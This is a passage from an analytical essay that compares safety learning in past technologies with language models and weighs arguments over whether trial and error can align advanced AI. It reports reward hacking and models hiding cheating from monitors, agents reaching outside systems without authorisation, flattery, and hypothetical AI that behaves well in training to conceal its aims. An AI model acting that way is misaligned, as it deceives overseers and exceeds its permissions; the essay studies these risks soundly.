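A developer who had checked only the model's stated beliefs would have expected the second remedy to work. Even the first remedy is not fully established, because an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues, cited by Jose and Stastny, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Another idea is to give a model a good character before reinforcement learning, but *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that this did not prevent reward hacking either.

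Developers can also fix the flaws in the scoring one by one, though this gets harder as training tasks become more realistic. Or they can have a monitor penalise any cheating it detects, but the model may learn to hide its cheating. Charles Ofria had the same problem with digital organisms that evolved to behave differently in his test environment.

### When cheating takes over

Cheating that is very rare at first can become the main behaviour within one training run. As a simplified model, suppose each step of training multiplies the odds of cheating by a constant $g$. If $h_t$ is the share of attempts that involve cheating after $t$ steps, then

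$$\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\; g^{\,t}$$

Suppose a model cheats once in 1,000 attempts at the start of training, and the odds of cheating grow by 20% per step. After 20 steps it still cheats less than 4% of the time, but after 38 steps it cheats in half of its attempts. A model that begins by cheating ten times as often reaches that rate after about 25 steps. But if a different training method makes the odds grow by 40% per step, the first model reaches it after only about 21. Measuring how often a model cheats before training is therefore not enough to predict when cheating will become common.

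Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found the same thing in real training runs, where models that cheated more at first did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. They built a simulator that tracks how likely a model is to solve each problem honestly, cheat, or do neither. After fitting it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they predicted when a model with 4 billion would reach that rate.

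The typical error was 11.3%. Predicting the larger model's later runs from five of its actual runs gave an error of 23.5%, presumably because runs with the same setup vary so much. The simulator also helped to find a better order for the training problems, which let a model train almost twice as long before cheating took over.

This is good evidence that developers can forecast a known kind of cheating, at least in small models. The experiments involved only two loopholes, both of which the researchers could already detect. Their method would not reveal a loophole that nobody knew existed.

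### Failures before release

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached outside systems without authorisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI had intended, but that calling it "rogue" did not necessarily mean the model had developed malicious goals.

In September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had gone ahead with the GPT-4o update because the metrics looked good. Astra's tests measured the behaviour that mattered, and the company acted on the results before the public could use the model.

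One failure that a company caught doesn't show how many it missed, but the method biologists use to count fish in a lake could give a rough estimate. Suppose two teams test a model separately. One finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's list, so its 15 are probably about half of all the failure modes, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about 5. The true number missed is probably higher, because teams with similar tools tend to overlook the same failures.

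### Failures per conversation

As with steamboat explosions, a growing list of AI incidents doesn't show that models are getting worse, because people are using them far more. The companies' published accounts of these cases don't include the figures needed to calculate a failure rate for each generation of models.

Experiments give only indirect evidence of how often released models misbehave, because they test how badly a model can behave under particular training or in particular tests. Training on insecure code had a stronger effect on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o, and reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily, seems to increase cheating.

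System cards, the documents in which OpenAI and other companies describe their safety tests for major releases, have a similar limitation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of certain difficult situations, and one conversation in 100,000 involves such a situation. It will misbehave in 2 conversations per million. If the next model misbehaves in only 10% of those situations, its system card will show an improvement. But if people give it more freedom and it gets into such situations ten times as often, it will misbehave in 10 conversations per million, five times the old rate.

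Companies could measure the failure rate directly by checking a random sample of conversations with each model, but the sample would have to be large. If 10,000 conversations contained no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, according to the rule of three. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, that rate would mean 150,000 failures a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1 failure in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 20,000, a company would need to check about 470,000 conversations from each model.

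Only another AI system could check that many, and its mistakes might outnumber the real failures. If it wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 1,000, there would be ten false alarms for every real failure at the higher of those two rates. People would have to review the flagged conversations, and some of the others to estimate how many failures the system had missed. When Li's team compared an existing AI judge's scores for malice with human scores, the correlation was only about 0.6.

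Faults that all users share are better counted by release than by conversation, since everyone who used the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, had the same model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year and withdrew one of them. That record alone is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

For agents that work alone for hours, a company would need to record the hours worked, what the agents had access to and how serious each failure was. The definition of a failure would also have to stay the same from one generation of agents to the next. Otherwise the failure rate could fall because the definition had narrowed, or rise because people had become better at noticing failures.

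## What the cases share and where they differ

These seven technologies lack comparable failure rates, so nobody can rank them by safety. We can still compare how much theory the builders had, how soon they discovered their mistakes, and what they could do about them.

### Seven technologies side by side

In the table below, "worst failure" means the most harmful one among the cases described so far. The worst failure of leaded petrol was a slow poisoning with no single date. The Chernobyl figure comes from *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that counts roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths.

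| Technology | Theory at the start | Feedback delay | Worst single failure | Reversible? | Adapts to correction? | Predicted well | Not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Little, and partly wrong | None for an explosion, decades for its causes | *Sultana*, 1865: probably over 1,500 deaths | Yes, in the next boiler | The boiler no, the crew yes | That high pressure would cause explosions | Why boilers burst |
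| Bridges | Good for steady loads | Hours to decades | Quebec, 1907: 75 deaths | Yes, by rebuilding | No | Strength under ordinary loads | Sideways buckling, twisting, swaying |
| Nuclear reactors and weapons | Strong | Hours to decades | Chernobyl, 1986: about 4,000 deaths, mostly projected | Not once radioactive material escapes | The reactor no, its operators yes | Reliability of most safety systems; danger of small leaks | Size of the xenon effect; yield of Castle Bravo |
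| Medicines | Weak | Minutes to years | Thalidomide: about 10,000 affected children | Sales yes, injuries no | Mostly no | Share of drugs that fail; average benefit | Rare harms; harms to people outside the trials |
| Leaded petrol and CFCs | Lead: a known poison. CFCs: almost none about ozone | Decades | Lead: perhaps 5,000 American deaths a year | Slowly | The chemicals no, the companies yes | Performance in engines and refrigerators | Lead's subtle effects on children; the ozone hole |
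| Maize, bacteria and evolved circuits | Little | Days to years | Corn blight, 1970: about 15% of the harvest | Yes, within about two years | Yes | Average fitness of the bacteria | Race T; growth on citrate; variants that cheated |
| Language models | Fitted formulas for the loss, little for behaviour | Days for flattery, unknown for slower harms | Agents reached outside systems without authorisation, 2026 | The model yes, its effects not always | Yes | Loss; general trend in test scores | Flattery; emergent misalignment |

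If a system adapts, a fix may stop working even if nobody changes the design. A bridge doesn't adapt to its new dampers, but Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test, and a language model may learn to hide its cheating from a monitor. People adapt too. Steamboat crews hung weights on safety valves, and the lead industry paid for most of the research on its own product.

### Four candidate rules

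In the table, averages seem easier to predict than failure modes. Yearly drug launches and the fitness of Lenski's bacteria both fit this pattern. Nuclear power fits it worst, because Rasmussen's team anticipated the kind of failure that struck Three Mile Island but probably underestimated the average rate of core melts. Core melts are rare and can share a cause, so the pattern probably holds only where the events being averaged are frequent and fairly independent.

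Another possible rule is that surprises cluster where designs leave their tested range. The Dee, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges all did so, and the Hanford reactor had 250 times the output of the one before it. Texas-cytoplasm maize doesn't fit this rule, because in 1970 farmers were growing much the same hybrids in the same fields as before, and the fungus changed. The rule is useful only if someone names the relevant dimension beforehand, as Sibly did with span and slenderness. Otherwise every surprise can be counted as leaving the range, and no case could disprove the rule. One could say, for example, that the maize had left its tested range because companies hadn't exposed it to race T of the fungus.

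Extrapolation beyond the tested range can go well, as it did with GPT-4's loss. To show that surprises cluster outside that range, someone would have to count the extrapolations that worked, such as the Forth Bridge, and nobody has done this for the cases here.

Correction ought to work best when failures are visible, frequent and survivable. Western steamboats and OpenAI's flattering model both fit this pattern. CFCs are the exception, because their harm was invisible without instruments, there was no series of small ozone holes to learn from, and the damage affected the whole planet. Yet some governments acted on a forecast, and most of the world followed within two decades. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a UN estimate that action on CFCs from 1987 avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The estimate depends on how fast CFC use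 would have grown otherwise, but it suggests that a good theory and a long series of measurements can partly replace learning from frequent failures.

Visible and frequent failures don't always lead people to fix the problem either. American boilers were still exploding almost daily in 1905, even though Britain had already shown how to prevent most such accidents.

The last rule is that theory reduces surprises but does not end them. Nuclear physics fits this rule well, since the physicists got the Hanford reactor nearly right but missed the size of the xenon effect. Bridges fit it worst, because the deflection theory helped to cause the surprise at Tacoma Narrows. Kaplan's scaling law misled developers in a similar way, with milder results. A theory may reduce the surprises in a given design, but builders then use their new confidence to build something longer, lighter or cheaper.

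### Merton's sources of surprise

Scholars have proposed more general explanations of why technologies surprise people. In a 1936 article, the American sociologist Robert Merton described five sources of the unanticipated consequences of purposeful action. People may not know enough to foresee the consequences. They may make an error, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore other effects. Their values may require them to act regardless of the consequences. And a public prediction may change what people do, so that it no longer comes true.

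The table has examples of most of these. Midgley's team lacked the knowledge to foresee what CFCs would do to ozone. The designers of Tacoma Narrows made the error of trusting past success, and the sellers of leaded petrol had $36 million a year at stake. Molina and Rowland's warning changed the outcome it predicted, because governments cut CFCs partly in response. None of the seven cases is a clear example of values overriding concern about consequences.

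Merton's list is too easy to apply after the result is known. TeGenero's trust in monkey tests could count as ignorance or as error, and leaded petrol fits at least two of the sources. A builder can use the list to know what kinds of mistake to look for, but not to predict which one will happen or how likely it is, so no case in the table could disprove it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the more definite claim that people can control a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind this claim, about time, knowledge and power.

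Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised people to keep several options open and to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply, such as many small units instead of a few huge ones. The price is a loss of economies of scale. Suppose an inflexible design saves an amount $s$, but costs $K$ more to replace if it turns out to be a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is $p$, the flexible design is the better choice on average when

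$$pK > s$$

If the inflexible design saves $10 million but would cost an extra $200 million to replace, the flexible one is better whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. When people don't know in advance what a correction will cost, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs. Hybrid maize was fairly correctable because farmers buy new seed every year, and GPT-4o was correctable because OpenAI had kept the previous version.

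He also wanted more criticism of experts. According to Genus and Stirling, he warned of a "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field. He named it after the same Robert Kehoe whose safety threshold for lead stood for decades.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience has refuted the strongest form of the dilemma. A new technology can carry an old, well-understood risk, because new machines involve the same elements and laws of chemistry as old ones. Regulators have often reduced such risks, though usually after the technology had spread. According to the article, the harder cases include those in which scientists discover a new way for something to cause harm, as with CFCs.

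Midgley's two products, leaded petrol and CFCs, only partly support this. Lead was a known poison, yet governments took about four times as long to act on early warnings about leaded petrol as on those about CFCs. Measured from each product's introduction, the delays are much closer, at 52 years for leaded petrol and 57 for CFCs. The knowledge half of Collingridge's dilemma explains the delay with CFCs quite well. With lead, people knew enough to investigate much earlier, and the companies' power explains more of the delay.

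### Perrow and high-reliability organisations

Another American sociologist, Charles Perrow, drew on his work on Three Mile Island to argue in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Such systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly work out. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Operators must improvise to deal with unexpected interactions, but tight coupling requires fixed procedures, and Perrow doubted that one organisation could manage both.

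In these terms, the bomb at Bikini was far more tightly coupled than the reactor at Hanford, because the Hanford staff had a night to think about the problem.

Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, though. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats civil aviation and nuclear power as successes because operators built precautions into equipment, training and routines. It reports that fatal air accidents have declined for decades. It also reports that radiation from Three Mile Island and Fukushima will probably kill nobody or almost nobody, but it attributes about fifty deaths to the Fukushima evacuation. The record of core melts supports both Perrow's claim that accidents happen and the article's claim that they are rare. Perrow's claim is hard to test because any accident rate above zero is consistent with it.

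The theory also leaves out much of the harm in the table. Thalidomide was a pill and leaded petrol was a fuel with an additive, and both injured thousands of people without a rapid chain of unexpected events.

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. These organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and encouraged staff to report their own mistakes. In an emergency, authority could pass to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. This directly counters Perrow's claim that no organisation can combine strict procedures with improvisation.

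But choosing organisations for their good records makes luck look like skill. Suppose that 100 organisations are equally careful and each has a 10% chance of a serious accident every year. After ten years, about 35 of them will still have had none ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). A researcher who visited only those 35 would find plenty of good habits, and might not learn that the other 65 had the same ones. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear weapons forces, which had never had an accidental detonation or launch, and found a long series of close calls.

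Habits such as constant training and reporting mistakes may still make aircraft carriers safer, but carrier crews practise landings thousands of times and see most errors at once. The same habits would have done little for a company selling CFCs, because its staff could have reported every mistake they noticed and still missed the damage to the ozone layer.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

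In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people are less safe overall if nobody may try a new technology until it has been shown to be safe. In his view, such a rule denies people the new technology's benefits and leaves them with the dangers of the old one. It also prevents small errors that they would have learned from. And it makes people less healthy by making their society poorer, because wealth pays for clean water, medicine and better buildings.

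He did think preventing a danger made sense when people could predict it with confidence and the remedy was itself fairly safe, as with most vaccines. Otherwise he preferred that they develop resilience, the ability to cope with trouble once it comes.

Coal shows why the dangers of older technologies matter. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. Three Chernobyl accidents a year, at about 4,000 deaths each, would kill fewer. The comparison counts only deaths, not the land that people had to abandon, but it shows that banning a dangerous technology can cause deaths. The refrigerants that CFCs replaced were also dangerous, because they could poison a family in its kitchen.

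Wildavsky's argument is much weaker where people learn about errors late. Millions of people were breathing lead long before anyone could measure its effects on children, so there were no small errors to learn from. His exceptions don't cover this case, because they apply only to dangers that someone can predict with confidence. But a rule requiring proof of safety would not have stopped CFCs either.

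Staged drug trials can reveal harms before a drug is widely used, but only harms that appear during a trial and in the kind of people who take part.

### How common are false alarms?

Wildavsky's case would be stronger if regulators often acted against dangers that turned out not to exist. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of technologies and products, all involving missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. The agency's later report covered the subject in a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, based on a journal article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

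They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, most of them from a handful of books. A case counted as genuine only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four passed:

- In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came.
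- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- From the late 1960s it approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.
- In 1971 it decided that farmers should plant extra maize in case southern corn leaf blight returned. The blight did return, but with much less damage, probably because of the weather.

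The maize case therefore includes a missed warning in 1970 and a false alarm in 1971. The false alarm was rather odd, though, because the disease was real and the government restricted nothing.

The swine flu vaccination programme was the only one of the four cases that caused deaths as well as costs. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme. They stopped it after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, the kind of flexible choice Collingridge favoured, but other officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

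Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their table supports this less strongly than its count of 4 false alarms in 88 cases suggests. The other 84 are 28 real risks, 32 undecided cases, 11 alarms on which no regulator acted, and 13 others that they excluded because critics had defined the risk too narrowly or because fighting one risk created another. Among the cases they labelled either real or false, 1 in 8 was false. If all the undecided risks also turned out not to exist, and regulators had acted on every one, the share would be 36 out of 64, or more than half.

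Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that some of the risks the study classified as real may not be. He says it treated deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and uncertain statistical associations as causes. For example, it counted the assumed exposure of children to contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. This is a serious objection, because criteria that count uncertain risks as real will make false alarms look rare however many there are. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but stand by their main finding.

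The Scientific Alliance, in a hostile review on Cambridge Network, also calls "high confidence" a subjective judgement. It wrongly says that the chapter treats the supposed danger of the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine as undecided. The chapter reports that large studies found no link with autism, but excludes the case because no government restricted the vaccine. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of regulation, but leaves out a false alarm that led some parents to refuse vaccination.

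Critics of regulation also made mistakes. Seven of the alleged false alarms in the table, including acid rain and global warming, are credited to a later book by Wildavsky. Hansen and Tickner judged five of the seven to be real risks and none to be a false alarm. Even if Cox is right about some of them, the lists of supposed overreactions clearly included real dangers.

These cases don't show whether false alarms are more common than missed warnings. The agency's editors chose the 14 missed warnings as examples, and critics chose the 88 alleged false alarms to make a point. A fair comparison would follow up every warning that scientists gave in some period. It would also need to estimate what people lost when a useful product never appeared, but such losses leave few records.

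### What seven technologies cannot establish

The seven technologies have a similar problem, because they are not a random sample. The table leaves out the bicycle, the zip fastener, and the inventions that failed in a workshop without hurting anyone.

Even a random sample of seven technologies would give only a rough estimate of how often trial and error leads to serious surprises. If all seven had seriously surprised their builders, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 65% of technologies do so ($0.65^7 \approx 0.05$).

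The table also can't show which conditions make a technology safe. Suppose that three of the seven did well and four did badly. A yes-or-no feature assigned by coin toss would have a 1 in 64 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in either direction. With 20 such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 27%. Real features also tend to occur together. By the time engineers understood steam, they also had better steel and stricter inspectors, so the table can't be used to separate their contributions.

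Some of the evidence is also missing because it is too early to collect it. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and if language models cause some harm that emerges as slowly as the harm from leaded petrol did, it may not be clear until the 2070s.

Harms large enough to end civilisation are missing from the table for another reason: nobody would be left to record them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses research that some experts thought might carry such a risk, including work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and later experiments in particle colliders. Other experts thought the danger remote or impossible. Both kinds of research went ahead after expert reviews, and no disaster followed. According to the article, this might reflect good judgement or luck. A few more experiments without a disaster would not settle which.

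A better test of the four rules would start with technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. A historian could draw 200 patents from 1900 at random, keep those that were later used, and record what the makers of each expected and what happened. Many of these cases would probably be dull, and the present table lacks dull cases.

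## Whether trial and error can make advanced AI safe

Most people in the dispute over advanced AI accept that trial and error has made many technologies safer, but they disagree about whether it will still work on AI systems more capable than the people testing them. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people want it to. Some researchers expect to achieve it by finding and fixing faults, as boiler makers did, while others expect that method to fail when it matters most.

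### Wentworth's argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a well-known case for pessimism in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). It has four steps:

1. Engineers usually solve problems by trial and error.
2. If people can align AI in this way, humanity will probably survive, because they will fix the problems they see.
3. So if AI does kill everyone, the design loop has probably broken somewhere.
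4. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk should therefore concentrate on cases in which the loop breaks.

Even an optimist can accept the first three steps, because they imply that most of the risk comes from cases in which the loop breaks, not that the risk is large. Suppose the loop has a 90% chance of working, with a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 50% risk if it doesn't. The total risk is then about 6%, and roughly 85% of it comes from the cases in which the loop breaks.

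Wentworth described how the loop could break. AI might improve so suddenly that developers get only one chance to design the first dangerous system. Or a system might have aims of its own and behave well during testing to hide them. These two dangers were already familiar, and he thought some less dramatic failures would happen more reliably.

Trial and error can fail when people hide problems while trying to fix them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so it fails silently and customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, has the same flaw. Training on their ratings removes faults that the raters notice but favours faults that they consistently overlook, even if the model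 isn't very capable.

Developers may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, and publishes the plans. The generator works, but nobody thought to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. An AI could warn its users without being asked, but they might be unable to check the warning. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who has never seen gunpowder and gets conflicting advice about it. The lord can't tell who is right without learning a lot of chemistry or risking an explosion. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which fits less well because scientists had warned about lead before the fuel went on sale.

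Finally, trial and error can improve only what people can measure. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether to vote for her. A campaign can try many messages and see which ones win votes, but it can't quickly measure whether Bob chose well.

One objection to Wentworth's claim about AI is that organisations hide problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. This may be true, but it also means that past survival is little help in testing his claim.

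### Between success and failure

One commenter objected that Wentworth had set up a false choice between a trial-and-error loop that works and one that fails. The commenter argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it might still prevent disaster if making AI safe is only moderately hard.

Wentworth answered that companies will train away visible problems anyway, because their customers complain. Let $d$ be the amount of trial and error that alignment needs, $c$ the amount that companies will do for commercial reasons, and $r$ the amount that alignment researchers add. The researchers' work changes the outcome only if

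$$c < d \le c + r$$

Suppose $c$ is 40 and $r$ is 10. If $d$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the extra work has a 10% chance of changing the outcome. If $d$ is almost certainly below 20 or above 80, the extra work has almost no chance of doing so. Wentworth thinks a near miss is very unlikely and $d$ is almost certainly too large for trial and error to succeed.

The objection seems right, because Wentworth's advice depends on how likely the middle cases are, and neither he nor the commenter had data on that. He also seems too confident in commercial incentives. OpenAI released its flattering update without testing for flattery, although such a test would have taken fairly little work.

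### An 11% chance of success

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) imagines an AI called Yunna that can do the work of about a thousand very clever people. In situations like those in its training, Yunna is more or less corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. Its developers read its reasoning, examine its internal activity and set traps to catch misbehaviour. Harms asks whether the developers could gradually make it fully corrigible.

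He thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. Wentworth agrees, but is sure that it would fail, while Harms is not. Harms grouped Wentworth's dangers into three and guessed how likely each was to cause disaster: 25% for sudden jumps in ability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for or measure. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

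$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.11$$

Harms described this as thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on how he grouped the dangers. If deception and hidden problems each had a 50% chance of causing disaster, and confusion and bad measurements each had a 70% chance, the chance of success would fall below 2%. If the three dangers tended to occur in the same circumstances instead of independently, the chance of success could be as high as 30%.

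Harms expected Yunna to search its own mind for signs of scheming. In the comments, Wentworth objected that training can reward only what a model outputs, so it can favour text that sounds like the result of an honest search but can't directly favour the search itself. Harms compared this to testing whether a student understands algebra. A student might pass one test by cheating or learning a few tricks, but a teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for explanations. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding.

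Wentworth replied that inferring something hard to observe from something easy to observe rarely works in practice, because people usually misunderstand how the two are related. He thinks they would do better to ignore the observation.

That advice is too strong, since Herbert Needleman learned a lot about children's past exposure to lead from their teeth. But Robert Kehoe's blood tests misled people for decades, and Llama 3.3's stated beliefs predicted its behavior poorly. A good test of an AI system therefore needs an independent check that the test measures the right thing.

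### The steam engine on Olah's scale

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be. Its levels are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and impossible. Apollo was the programme that put people on the Moon. P vs. NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, uses rough estimates from AI models to try to quantify the scale. It gives 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for steam engine safety and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo. People have spent perhaps 3,600 to 27,000 person-years on AI safety so far, and the essay guesses that the work is 10–20% done. This would put alignment between the steam engine and Apollo. The estimates are very uncertain, and different AI models sometimes gave ranges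 for the same quantity that didn't overlap.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, takes the steam engine to represent a world in which developers only need to train away faults they can easily detect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says he expects them to succeed in that world. But he thinks alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo program, and that developers have seen little evidence either way.

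His main reason is that people could still check what models were doing in 2025. If a person can read a record of a model's actions and recognise a fault, developers can correct it and try again. That may stop working when the actions are too complex for people to judge. Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath suggest that models are getting closer to superhuman in mathematics, but people can check mathematical answers more easily than a plan for running a company.

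Hubinger is most worried about training AI systems on long tasks in the real world. If developers reward a system for making a business profitable over several years, they may also reward it for gathering money and influence. A system with long-term aims would have a reason to behave well during training, so that developers wouldn't change those aims. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25%. He put the chance of misalignment arising just from training a model to predict text at 5–10%, and later lowered it to 1–5%.

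*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes his optimism about the easier world. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes, which he allegedly crashed into a wall. In the reply's thought experiment, the reader is building such a vehicle in 1765 and knows that any serious mistake will be fatal. Earlier pumps had not needed brakes, so even a careful builder might forget them.

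Commenters replied that Hubinger's "steam engine" world already excludes this problem, because developers there don't have to succeed the first time. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the word "difficulty". If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Someone with a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Steamboat builders had hundreds of explosions to learn from. An estimate of how many person-years it took to make steamboats safe doesn't show whether anyone could have done it without those explosions.

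The reply gives a second reason for pessimism, which holds even if alignment is easy. A company might know what it needs to do but skip the work because it fears that a competitor will build advanced AI first.

### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, has long argued that people must align the first sufficiently dangerous AI on the first try, because they won't be able to correct it afterwards. Paul Christiano (2022) agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this claim with a different one, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures.

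Christiano thinks researchers can learn a great deal by reproducing small versions of alignment failures, testing ways of reading a model's internal activity, and studying deception in weaker systems. Hubinger similarly recommends deliberately training misaligned models, so that researchers know what a good test should find. The builders of the Hanford reactor also learned from smaller reactors, but they still needed DuPont's spare tubes to cope with the xenon.

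Christiano also disputes how big the last step will be, because developers can keep training and correcting AI as it becomes more capable. They need not rely on methods they have tested only on much weaker systems. He expects AI to help with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He compares such training to breeding people for friendliness, which he thinks would probably make them friendly across the present range of human ability but might fail far beyond it.

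Christiano is still worried because companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. If a bridge designer ignores gravity, the bridge soon collapses, but an AI company may make money for years before a serious alignment failure. Even if experiments provided the necessary knowledge, companies could still ignore it.

### Neural networks as complex adaptive systems

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like ecosystems or financial markets. Such systems are often hard to control. For example, if a city widens its roads to reduce congestion, more people may decide to drive. Engineers normally make systems safe by using reliable parts, separating them and adding backups. Steinhardt thinks these methods are inadequate when the parts adapt to one another and the system's behaviour can't be traced to any single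 part.

He drew six lessons from other complex adaptive systems:

- Make bad behaviour difficult from the start, instead of tightening the rules gradually.
- Be willing not to build some systems at all.
- Use a variety of AI models, so that they are less likely to share a fault.
- Avoid feedback loops in which an AI rapidly increases its own abilities or changes its goals.
- Start with a small, safe system and keep it safe as it grows.
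- Train models to pursue limited aims and stop.

Steinhardt fears that weak overseers could help a model learn deception, much as weak doses of antibiotics help bacteria become resistant. Suppose a bacterium needs three mutations to survive a full dose, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring. The chance that one cell gets all three at once is 1 in $10^{24}$. But a weak dose lets bacteria with one mutation survive and multiply, so their descendants can acquire the others later. Similarly, each improvement in oversight could favour slightly better deception.

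This is a problem for anyone who wants to improve models and their overseers together in small steps. Steinhardt suggests starting with high-quality oversight. But one reader objected that such oversight is impossible once a model is much more capable than its overseers, so this advice may help mainly with earlier systems.

Steinhardt conceded an important difference, which is that an artificial neuron can't adapt by itself as the people, animals and companies in his other examples can. He suggested that groups of neurons might still act somewhat like agents, and compared them to compulsions in a human brain that resist treatment. He also pointed out that models interact with people who adapt. He admitted that resistance to change and unplanned goals, the most serious problems of complex adaptive systems, were not yet common in neural networks.

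The comparison seems strongest during training, when each weight changes in response to the data and to the other weights. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and users and developers do most of the adapting. ChatGPT's flattery came partly from a feedback loop in which OpenAI trained the model on users' reactions and users then reacted to the updated model.

### Systems that nobody designed in detail

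Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

One of their reasons is that developers grow modern AI instead of crafting it. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* stress that AI runs on computers but violates many assumptions people make about ordinary software. Nobody chose the individual weights of a language model. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes the same point about the field, where researchers once tried to develop a theory of thinking but most now train enormous networks without trying to understand minds.

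Training a model to seem friendly may not make it friendly in new situations. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird". They expect the difference between seeming friendly and being friendly to matter most when an AI becomes capable enough to do things it couldn't do in training.

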